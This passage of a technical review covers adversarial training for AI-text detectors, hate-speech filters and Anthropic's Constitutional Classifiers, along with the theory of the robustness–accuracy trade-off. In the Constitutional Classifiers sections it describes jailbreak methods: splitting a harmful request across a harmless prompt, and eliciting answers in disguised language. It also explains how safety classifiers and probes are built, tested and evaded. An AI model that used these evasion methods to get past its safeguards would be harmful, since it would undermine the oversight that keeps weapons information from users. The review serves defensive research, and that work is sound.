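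This comparison changes the type of attack as well as the schedule. A cleaner comparison kept GREATER's method but stopped updating the attacker, so the detector trained on static texts. After one pass through the data, paraphrasing succeeded against this version 59.0% of the time and against the normal version 57.6% of the time. After six passes, the figures were 34.1% and 3.5%. Neither version had trained on paraphrases. This is the best evidence in these papers that the alternation itself helps. A stronger attacker also helped. As Li and colleagues let it make more queries during training, paraphrasing's success rate fell from 10.8% to 3.5%.

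The paper's headline figure puts GREATER 0.67 percentage points ahead of the best rival, a detector called OUTFOX. This understates the gain, because OUTFOX faced only the attacks that do not search for weaknesses in the detector. On those attacks, the average success rate was 1.8% against GREATER and 6.2% against OUTFOX. However, the results may make GREATER look better than it is, because the attack success rate does not account for false alarms. GREATER's own attacker also still beat the finished detector almost half the time, although it needed about 191 queries per text, compared with 63 against an undefended detector.

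### Learning from a few dozen examples

RADAR and GREATER had thousands of training texts. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, May 2026) looked at detectors with only 32 to 256 labelled examples. The paper's system, REACT, has an attacker that changes the pair of examples in its prompt but never updates its language model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama.

The attacker keeps a pool of texts, starting with the training examples and adding every rewrite. A surrogate model scores the pool and picks the most human-looking and the most machine-looking text. Llama then rewrites the input to imitate the style of the human-looking text and avoid that of the machine-looking one. The surrogate is trained to predict the label that the real detector gives the rewrite, so its choices gradually come to reflect what the detector misses.

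The detector trains on each original text and, at half weight, on its rewrite, which is always labelled "machine", even if a human wrote the original. A second loss pushes the cosine similarity between the detector's internal representations of the two versions to at least 0.9 if the original was machine-written, and to at most 0.3 if it was human-written. A human text and its rewrite have the same content but opposite labels, which makes the topic less useful for classification.

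Duan and colleagues compared REACT with eight other detectors on four data sets, using three random samples of training texts at each training-set size. They then attacked every detector in four ways that REACT had not trained on: word replacement, paraphrasing, translation into German and back, and rewriting by DeepSeek V3.2 in imitation of human examples. The last method is similar to that of REACT's own attacker but uses a far larger model. On average, 10.0% of attacks on REACT succeeded, 3.7 percentage points fewer than against the best rival in each setting.

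REACT's feedback from the detector affects only the choice of the two examples, so when Duan and colleagues replaced these with a fixed instruction to write like a human, they also removed the feedback. The detector was still more robust than a plain RoBERTa classifier on three data sets, but much less robust on RAID, the hardest of the four. At the two larger training sizes on RAID, attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time against the plain classifier, 61.7% with the fixed instruction and 18.5% with full REACT. Training on poor rewrites can evidently do more harm than training on none. The experiment doesn't show whether the feedback or simply having a human example to imitate made the difference.

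### What 32 more labels can do

The results on DetectRL, the easiest of the four data sets, show when co-training is worthwhile. PECOLA, listed in the table, is a detector designed for small training sets. It uses no adversarial training.

| Labelled examples | Plain RoBERTa: accuracy | PECOLA: accuracy | REACT: accuracy | Plain RoBERTa: attack success | REACT: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
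| 32 | 86.08 | 50.24 | 99.46 | 10.84 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 99.43 | 93.78 | 99.82 | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 95.54 | 99.93 | 99.74 | 1.87 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 98.08 | 99.97 | 99.79 | 1.82 | 0.26 |

With 32 labelled examples, REACT classified about 268 more of the 2,000 test texts correctly than the plain detector. With 64, its lead was about eight texts, and with 128, PECOLA was ahead by about four. Labelling another 32 texts therefore raised accuracy on ordinary inputs almost as much as adding the attacker, surrogate and retrieval pool. A developer who can collect those labels should probably do that first.

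One unlucky sample could explain the plain detector's dip at 128 examples, so the dip is not evidence that more data hurts. Each setting had three runs, and the standard deviation at 128 examples was 6.69 points, which is what two runs near 99.4% and one near 88% would produce.

Even the large gap at 32 examples is partly due to the threshold. The plain detector's accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) imply that it missed about 28% of machine-written texts and flagged almost no human ones. If its threshold had been set to flag 1% of human texts, it would have caught 84% of the machine-written ones, and its accuracy would have been about 92%. REACT's training adds up to 96 rewrites, all labelled "machine", to the 32 originals, and this alone would make a detector that rarely flags text flag more of it.

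The other data sets show the same trend less abruptly. The accuracies below are averages over all four data sets. The attack success rates leave out RAID. Duan and colleagues did not report a rate there for the plain detector at the smaller sizes because it was too inaccurate.

| Labelled examples | Plain RoBERTa: accuracy | REACT: accuracy | Plain RoBERTa: attack success | REACT: attack success |
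|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 26.0 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 15.0 | 5.2 |
| 128 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| 256 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 11.1 | 6.3 |

REACT's advantage in accuracy shrinks from 8.6 points to 1.4 as labels are added. Its advantage under attack also shrinks but does not disappear, since ordinary labelled text contains few examples of what an attacker would write. Co-training therefore seems both to compensate for scarce data and to expose the detector to inputs that ordinary data leaves out. The second benefit lasts longer as labels are added.

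Co-training does not always help when data is scarce. With 32 examples from RAID, the plain detector was right 72.1% of the time, RADAR 56.9% and GREATER 53.9%. GREATER was flagging nearly every text, since its F1 score was 65.9% and a detector that flags everything in a balanced test gets 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7%. REACT avoided this and reached 79.3% accuracy, but Fast-DetectGPT, which computes a statistic from an existing language model and uses labels only to calibrate it, reached 86.4%.

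### How co-training goes wrong

An attacker may find one trick that works and repeat it. The detector then learns the trick and improves against its partner, but not against other attacks. RADAR includes a bonus for varied output to discourage this. REACT is more exposed to the problem than it looks, because the surrogate's choice of examples doesn't depend on the text to be rewritten, so at any given moment every input would be rewritten in imitation of the same passage. Duan and colleagues point to fluctuating loss curves as a sign that the attacker had not settled into a fixed pattern, but the attacker's loss measures only how well the surrogate predicts the detector's labels. Comparing the rewrites with one another would be a more direct check.

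Rewriting a text can also change its correct label. Suppose an attacker trained against a hate-speech detector learns to delete the insult from a post. The post is now harmless, and a developer who adds it to the training set as hate speech teaches the detector to raise false alarms. The label does not change in this way for machine-written text, because a machine's rewrite of it is still machine-written, whatever it says. However, RADAR's reward does not include keeping the meaning. In an example from the REACT paper, a neutral one-sentence description of a video game becomes a chatty personal recommendation with opinions that were not in the original. Someone who needed the description could not use the rewrite, so any sensible capability set would exclude this evasion.

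A passage's "machine-written" label can be doubtful even before the attacker changes the text. In a small case study, Hu and colleagues looked for the passage with this label that RADAR rated least likely to be machine-written. It was a news report by a human with a few words added at the end, and RADAR gave it a 0.3% probability of being machine-written. People should read a sample of the successful evasions during training, and read more if the false positive rate rises.

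The two models may also keep returning to the same few weaknesses, as the spammer and the filter did in the simulation by Dalvi and colleagues. The losses can look normal while this happens, so to notice it a developer has to save copies of the attacker during training and test each new detector against all of them. Mixing old rewrites into later batches should help, but none of the three systems is described as doing this. RADAR empties its store of rewrites after every round, and REACT reuses old rewrites only as examples for the attacker. GREATER shows no sign of cycling against paraphrasing, where attack success fell on each of the six passes.

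RADAR's procedure for choosing the final detector would miss cycling, because it keeps the version with the best AUROC on a validation set of human texts and original machine texts, with no paraphrases. Validating against an additional attacker that takes no part in training would expose both cycling and the other common fault, a detector overfitted to the attacker it trained with. A gap like the one between 0.922 and 0.857 in RADAR's results is the sign of this overfitting.

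### Measuring a different signal

A detector can become tuned to its training text as well as to the attacker it trains with. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the published RADAR detector on text from fields it had not trained on. Its AUROC was 0.62 on legal texts and 0.21 on medical ones, where it usually ranked human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. They suspect that detectors of this kind learn the vocabulary of their training data.

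Their own system, WaveDetect, published in June 2026, has no attacker. For robustness, it tries to measure something that a change of wording should disturb less. A small language model reads the text and records how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. WaveDetect treats this sequence of probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording. A wavelet transform breaks the signal into fast and slow fluctuations at each point in the text, and an image classifier looks for patterns in the result. The idea is that text generators usually avoid improbable words, which smooths the signal, while human writers produce irregular spikes.

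WaveDetect has two versions, both trained on RAID, and comparing them shows how much the signal achieves by itself. The training data for the "base" version excluded attacked texts and texts generated with random sampling. The data for the "all" version included both, with eleven kinds of attack such as look-alike characters, misspellings and paraphrases. The table gives AUROC, with the RAID figures averaged over ordinary and attacked texts.

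| Test | RADAR | Binoculars | WaveDetect, base | WaveDetect, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.979 |
| Medical and legal texts | 0.416 | 0.923 | 0.826 | 0.956 |
| Later versions of GPT-4o | 0.785 | 0.836 | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Later versions of Claude Sonnet | 0.780 | 0.841 | 0.877 | 0.818 |

On RAID, the new signal without the added data was no better than Binoculars, an older detector that compares two language models' predictions and needs no training. The added data accounted for most of the improvement. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the base version caught 7.8% of machine-written texts and the full version caught 54.7%. The choice of wavelets mattered less. Replacing them with a simpler Fourier transform, while keeping the same training data, lowered AUROC by less than two percentage points.

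Liu and colleagues say that the base version was noticeably weaker against invisible spaces and look-alike characters. These edits leave the text unchanged to a human reader but break up the tokens, so the probabilities that the detector measures become meaningless. The full version was trained on such edits and handled them well, though paraphrasing remained the most damaging attack against it. The full version also added the sampled texts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the attacks alone.

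The added data also had a cost. On newer models that neither version had trained on, the full version did worse than the base version every time, by 0.04 to 0.06. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacked texts blurred the boundary between human and machine writing. (Most of these "newer" models date from 2023 and 2024, so the test says little about text from today's.)

WaveDetect outperforms RADAR on RAID, but it trained on about six million texts from that collection and RADAR trained on none, so the result is not a fair comparison between signals and co-training. The full version of WaveDetect also trained on the same eleven attacks used in the test. None of these attacks learned from WaveDetect's scores, so the tests do not show how long its signal would remain effective against an attacker trained against it.

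## Collecting attacks from people and language models

An attacker model trained against a detector may learn to repeat a single trick if that trick earns enough reward. People write more varied attacks. They know slang and current events, can tell whether a reworded threat is still a threat, and try something else when an approach stops working. But they are slow and expensive, so developers also use language models to write attacks.

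### The collection cycle

Projects of this kind follow roughly the same cycle:

1. Attackers try to get inputs past the current detector and state the correct label for each one. They usually see the detector's decision at once, so they can adapt.
2. Other people check the labels.
3. The developer adds variants of the attacks, including harmless inputs that look almost the same.
4. The developer retrains the detector on the original data and every round of attacks so far.
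5. The attackers start again on the new detector.

Step 2 matters more than it may seem. An apparent failure is a case where the detector and the attacker disagree, and sometimes the attacker is wrong. Suppose the detector is right about a share *a* of the submissions, and attackers mislabel a share *e* of them, independently of the detector's errors. The share of apparent failures that are really labelling mistakes is

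$$\frac{ae}{ae+(1-a)(1-e)}$$

If attackers mislabel 3% of their examples, those mistakes make up 7% of the apparent failures of a detector that is right 70% of the time, and 37% for one that is right 95% of the time. This share grows as the detector improves, and training on the mislabelled examples would teach it errors.

### Crowdworkers against a filter for offensive messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran an early version of this cycle. They trained a filter on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages they considered offensive but the filter marked as safe. They collected 1,000 such messages in each of three rounds and retrained the filter after each round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. For comparison, they collected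 another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to get past a filter.

The two sets of messages differ in the way one would hope. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of those written to beat the filter, which relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. The table gives the F1 score for offensive messages after three rounds. (The original filter scores zero in the last row because workers submitted only messages that it had missed.)

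| Test messages | Original filter | Trained on ordinary messages | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Offensive messages written with no filter to beat | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Messages written to beat the filter | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Both retrained filters had the same amount of new data, so the attack-trained filter's lead of about 26 points in the last row comes from the attacks and not just from more training. But on the Wikipedia comments, its precision and recall imply about 2.5 times as many false alarms as the original filter, compared with 1.3 times for the filter trained on ordinary messages. One likely reason is that every collected attack was offensive, while the safe examples came from ordinary small talk, so the added negation and metaphor appeared mostly in the offensive examples.

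The workers found each new filter harder to beat. In the first round, 74% of their attempts got through, compared with 31% in the second and 18% in the third. Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply, and 77% of the replies got past the hardened filter. Many were offensive only in context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" sounds friendly on its own but is offensive as a reply to someone who has just asked whether to hurt themselves.

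Three rounds of attacks had made the filter robust to one kind of attack, but it read only one message at a time, and detecting the next kind required context from previous messages. A new version, trained on these conversations and built to distinguish the last message from the earlier ones, had an F1 score of 66.4 when it could read the earlier messages and 59.0 when it could not.

### Hate speech and near-identical harmless examples

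In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators, rather than a crowd, write hateful entries for the detector to miss and harmless ones for it to flag. The annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds. From the second round on, they made half of the entries by slightly editing other entries to reverse the correct label. For example, an insult aimed at an ethnic group no longer counts as hate under the project's definition if its target is changed to the local council.

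The share of entries that fooled the detector fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The trend is hard to interpret. Annotators wrote the small edits without seeing the detector's response, so part of the first drop may come from including entries that weren't tuned to fool it. But the annotators were also gaining experience, which would hide some of the detector's improvement. The share of harmless entries wrongly flagged fell from 64.6% to 23.7%, while the share of hateful entries missed fell from 49.2% to 29.7% in the second round, then ended at 31.7%.

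Performance is easier to compare on a fixed test. Vidgen and colleagues trained detectors on growing amounts of data and tested them all on entries from the fourth round. They measured performance by averaging the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

| Training data | Score on fourth-round entries |
|---|---|
| Older public data sets and round 1 | 63.4 |
| The same, plus round 2 | 71.6 |
| The same, plus round 3 | 73.9 |
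| The same, plus round 4 | 72.9 |

Most of the gain came with the second round. A detector trained only on that round's roughly 10,000 entries, without the 468,928 entries in the public data sets, scored 74.9, higher than any detector in the table. The second round was the first to include label-reversing edits and the first in which annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses in hate detectors, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

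HateCheck is a separate collection of 3,728 test cases. The detector trained on the first round of attacks, before there were any label-reversing edits, was right on 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, where it did worse than its predecessor. The final detector was right on 95% and 93%. This fits the idea that the harmless near-copies taught it to tell hate speech from similar but harmless text. Overall accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, but the annotators' list of weaknesses overlaps with those HateCheck tests, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that the test may not be fully independent.

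The project's attackers also caused problems. Some annotators reused a sentence template and changed only the group it named, which the detector quickly learned to handle, so the researchers banned templates. When they reserved all of certain annotators' work for testing, performance dropped substantially, which suggests the detector had been learning individual writing habits. They then drew about half of each test set from people who had written none of the training data. Agreement about labels also fell as the entries became subtler, from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This makes checking most difficult in the late rounds, where it is most needed by the arithmetic above.

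### Does the benefit carry over to other data?

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either with a model to fool or without one, which ruled out the possibility that better writers had chosen the harder task. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of tests from other domains. The offensive-language filter similarly improved against attacks but did worse on Wikipedia comments.

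*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) examines the effect of continuing the collection for much longer. Running it for years on a broad task was impractical, so the researchers ran many small rounds, up to 20, on one fixed set of short passages. Workers wrote statements about each passage, and a model had to judge whether the passage supported them. Some workers had no model to fool, some faced a model that never changed, and some faced a model that learned from each round. In the long run, training on data collected with the continually updated model gave the most robust results.

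These findings are compatible because the studies differ in how long they collected data and what they tested on. A short campaign against one model gathers examples of that model's weaknesses, and training on them can give those weaknesses too much importance. If the model keeps learning, old tricks stop working and the workers have to look for others, so the data gradually covers more of the task. But the long study tested its models on new statements about the same passages, whereas Kaushik and colleagues tested theirs on material from elsewhere. Many rounds can make a model robust within an area that attackers have searched thoroughly, but neither study shows that this robustness extends further. The long study suggests that it might if the same method were applied to many more passages.

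Both studies are about reading comprehension, not detection. If their findings also apply to detectors, repeatedly collecting attacks should work best where the unwanted content is narrow and well defined.

### Constitutional Classifiers: generating attacks from written rules

Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks are meant for a narrow purpose, to stop its chatbot Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone without expertise would need help with many steps in a row, so the main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field.

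*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with two detectors, both language models adapted for classification. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads Claude's response as it is generated and can stop it at any word. The researchers had first tried training the chatbot itself on successful attacks, but what it learned did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

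They did not wait for people to supply enough attacks to train on. Most of the training data came from a list of rules, the "constitution", in these steps:

1. The researchers list restricted topics, such as acquiring or purifying certain chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products.
2. A version of Claude trained to answer everything writes questions on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals.
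3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them with known jailbreak techniques and combining these changes.
4. The researchers add large pools of ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifiers on the whole set.

This approach is fast because, when a new danger appears, the developer adds a rule and generates examples instead of spending months collecting them. The researchers also found that adding more kinds of rewriting in step 3 generally made classifiers more robust, which is fairly direct evidence that attack variants are useful training data. However, the rules, the techniques and the range of text the model can produce limit the variety of the examples.

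Adding data generated from the permitted topics improved robustness by over 40% compared with classifiers trained without it, which still had the pools of ordinary conversations. This data contains no attacks, but it trains the classifier to give harmless chemistry low scores. The developer can then lower the threshold and catch more attacks with the same number of false alarms. The hate-speech project's near-identical harmless entries probably helped for a similar reason.

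### When generated attacks make a detector worse

Sharma and colleagues also used automated red-teaming, in which a language model generates new attacks. They gave the model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. It outlined a whole conversation, filled in each stage, and tried the result on the target system. Other models judged whether the target had refused and whether its answer was harmful. Successful attacks served as examples for the next attempts.

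This produced a lot of bad training data. Many of the "successful" attacks had drifted from the original question and got an answer to a different one. Training on these attacks lowered the classifiers' performance. Training on every attack that passed the automatic checks also made the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests. The remedy was a stricter filter that kept an attack only if the answer contained enough of the information an unrestricted model gave when asked the original question directly.

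To balance the attacks, the researchers added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the automated attacks and harmless questions usually made up less than 2% of the training examples. The researchers found that this data improved the prototype they later opened to human testers, but they give no figure. They left this data out of the next system because the supposedly harmless questions were too similar to the restricted topics and added noise.

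Human attacks need filtering as well. The researchers took a random 10% of the prompts from their human testing and gave them to the unrestricted model, which has no safeguards. Only about 16% got an answer judged harmful. The testers had often changed a question so much to get it past the classifiers that it no longer asked for anything dangerous, which made the label "harmful" wrong.

### Two systems and two kinds of test

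For the human test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as the unrestricted model's. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

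The prototype, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to use. Blocking that much traffic also made attacks much easier to stop. The improved system raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers, and protection was similar on a subset built from techniques absent from its training data. But these attempts came from an automated collection. The human testers had not targeted the improved system, so the strongest evidence from people concerned the prototype.

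### What further attacks exposed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported more testing of the two-classifier design, in which testers found two general ways around it. In one, they scattered parts of a harmful request through an otherwise harmless prompt, so that the input classifier did not recognise it. In the other, they got Claude to answer in disguised language that the output classifier, which never saw the prompt, could not interpret.

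The disguises made Claude less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under another. This makes the answers less useful to an attacker, but the gap between the two suggests that better disguises are possible.

Like the offensive replies of 2019, some of these failures occurred because the detector had no access to the context. Anthropic therefore replaced the two detectors with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then keeps checking the prompt and response together as Claude writes the response.

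The researchers used their existing input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training, because they found that it also worked when it read whole exchanges. In this step, they used the attacks to find the weakness and fixed it by changing the classifier's input.

### How certain is the improvement?

Anthropic again paid people to attack both designs, this time with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, a drop from 18.7 to 8.8 per million queries.

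Two is a very small number to base a rate on. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and an exact 95% interval for the expected count, given *k* discoveries, is

$$\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.025}(2k),\ \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.975}(2k+2)\right]$$

where *χ²* with subscript *q* is the value below which a share *q* of the chi-squared distribution lies, and the number in brackets is its degrees of freedom. For 13 discoveries, the interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2. For two, it runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives

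- 10.0 to 32.0 per million for the old system;
- 1.1 to 32.0 per million for the exchange classifier.

The second interval covers almost the whole of the first, so the data is compatible with a large improvement and with none at all.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, so a direct test is useful. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have on average about 3.7 of the 15, and the chance of finding two or fewer there would be about 25%. Anthropic would need roughly 2.2 million queries to each system to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as the measured one.

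The real uncertainty is probably greater. A tester who finds a promising idea sends many related queries, so discoveries are not independent. Effort and skill also vary between campaigns. In addition, the old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one guarded Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this should matter little because the classifiers largely determine how robust the system is.

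There is still good reason to believe that the exchange classifier is better, because it can read something that the old output classifier could not, and the testers had shown that attacks exploited that gap. The vulnerability counts add only weak support.

### A cheaper system in two stages

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the decision. An alarm from the small classifier only triggers a check by the larger one, so the developer can give the small classifier a low threshold and accept many false alarms.

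Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this version, the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Despite the low discovery rate, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, the failure this system was built to prevent, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

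The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe on Claude's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining a probe with a separate classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

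Training the probe raised another labelling problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful response may begin with a harmless introduction. If the probe learns that every word of the response is harmful, it will raise alarms at innocent introductions. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and gave the averaged score *z* at each position *t* a weight in the training loss of

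$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Suppose *τ* = 1, the value they used, and the probe scores three positions in a harmful exchange at −2, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%, so the probe learns almost entirely from the highest-scoring position. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates on the worst false alarm, and training pushes that score down.

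Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The table compares all four systems, with intervals calculated as above.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval | Computation (old system = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 100 | 0.073% |
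| Exchange classifier | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence that they are better than the old design. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better, the chance of eight or fewer would be about 4.5%. But Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through, so this is not a controlled comparison.

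The reduction in computation is far too large to be due to chance. The final refusal rate of 0.05% is also low. It is much lower than the 0.38% in the 2025 paper and slightly lower than the 0.073% of the old design as rebuilt for this comparison, but slightly higher than the rates of the two intermediate systems.

### Attack data, architecture and newer models

Most of the changes between the table's rows are something other than added training attacks, so the differences in results can't be attributed simply to training on more attacks.

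The exchange classifier reads more context than the output classifier it replaced, which read only Claude's responses. It is also a larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Comparing it with an output-only classifier of the same size would show how much the added context helps by itself.

The cascade used newly trained classifiers, and the larger one was built on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The vulnerability rate stayed the same, and computation fell by a factor of 5.4. The updated larger classifier alone accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design and its other optimisations. In the last step, the probe reduced computation by another factor of eight. The vulnerability rate also fell from 8.8 to 5.1 per million queries, but this apparent gain in robustness is based on a single discovered vulnerability.

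None of these steps varied the amount of attack data while holding the rest of the system fixed. Cunningham and colleagues did look at the quantity of training data for the probe, and found that about a quarter of their full set was enough and more brought no improvement. The stored attempts in their tests came from red-teamers whose exchanges were never used to train the classifiers. This suggests that other red-teamers' exchanges were used, but they report no version trained without that data. Better evidence that attack data helps comes from 2025, when adding kinds of rewriting to the training set made otherwise similar classifiers more robust, and from the offensive-language filters of 2019, which differed only in how workers had written the new messages.

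## What adversarial training does to performance on ordinary inputs

Most of a detector's inputs come from people who are not trying to evade it. Training on attacks can also change how well the detector handles these ordinary inputs. Some researchers see lower accuracy on them as a tradeoff for robustness, and as unavoidable in certain conditions. Others have used attacks solely to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs, with some success. Most of the evidence for both views comes from image recognition and may not carry over to detectors of unwanted content.

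### Why robustness can cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and a large number *d* of weak features. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted towards the correct label by a small amount *η*.

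Suppose *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so *η* is three standard deviations, and the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one will do better than one that relies on the strong one.

An attacker who shifts every feature by 2*η*, or 0.06, moves the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

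A compromise between the two classifiers does not help much. Consider an input whose strong feature looks malicious and whose weak features look harmless. On ordinary data, the input is almost certainly harmless, and its strong feature is one of the 5% that mislead. Under attack, it is usually a malicious input with disguised weak features. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases. If *p* is the reliability of the strong feature and accuracy on ordinary data is at least 1 − *δ*, then

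$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum accuracy under attack by 19 points, however much training data is used. A classifier that is right on 96% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 76% of attacked ones, and at 99% the limit is 19%.

The proof assumes that the attacker can change all the weak features at once, that the strong feature is imperfect, and that the input contains nothing else that is both reliable and hard to change. These assumptions may not all hold for a real detector. The conserved features of malicious PDF files, for example, are useful evidence that an attacker cannot easily remove. And if attackers cannot change the weak features, a detector that stops using them loses accuracy without becoming more robust, which is another reason to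 train only on realistic attacks.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained image classifiers on data sets of different sizes. With few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly for handwritten digits. As they added data, the gain shrank and then became a loss. A likely reason is that many weak features in a small data set match the label by accident, and adversarial training makes the classifier rely on them less. In a large data set, the weak features that still match the label are real evidence, so relying on them less would lower accuracy.

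### TRADES: setting a price on robustness

If there is a trade-off, a developer will want to control it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error *R*ₙₐₜ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong with no attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to flip the answer. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

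$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is the score, *Y* is +1 or −1, *X′* is an altered version of *X*, and *φ* is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term is small when the score has the correct sign. The second is small when the original and altered inputs have scores of the same sign. Mądry and colleagues' objective compares the score of the altered input with the correct label, whereas TRADES compares it with the score of the original input.

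Training with a higher 1/*λ* sacrifices more accuracy on ordinary inputs for stability. The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR10, the set of small photographs that Mądry and colleagues used.

| 1/*λ* | Unaltered images | Images attacked with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 increases robustness by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4. Raising it further to 5 adds only 6 more points of robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy by about another 5. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, moving across the whole range increased robustness by 4.6 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.25.

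The theory behind TRADES needs a suitable loss function, a condition that most common losses meet. It also assumes that a permitted change leaves the correct label alone, which is doubtful in Zhang and colleagues' illustration of the trade-off. They place inputs on a line where the two classes alternate in stripes, each as wide as the attacker's reach. A classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs fails on every attacked one, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time on both. But an attacker who moves a point into the next stripe has turned it into a typical member of the other class. Keeping the original label is like counting a post as hate speech after its author has deleted the insult. Part of the trade-off measured on real detectors may likewise come from capability sets that are too broad.

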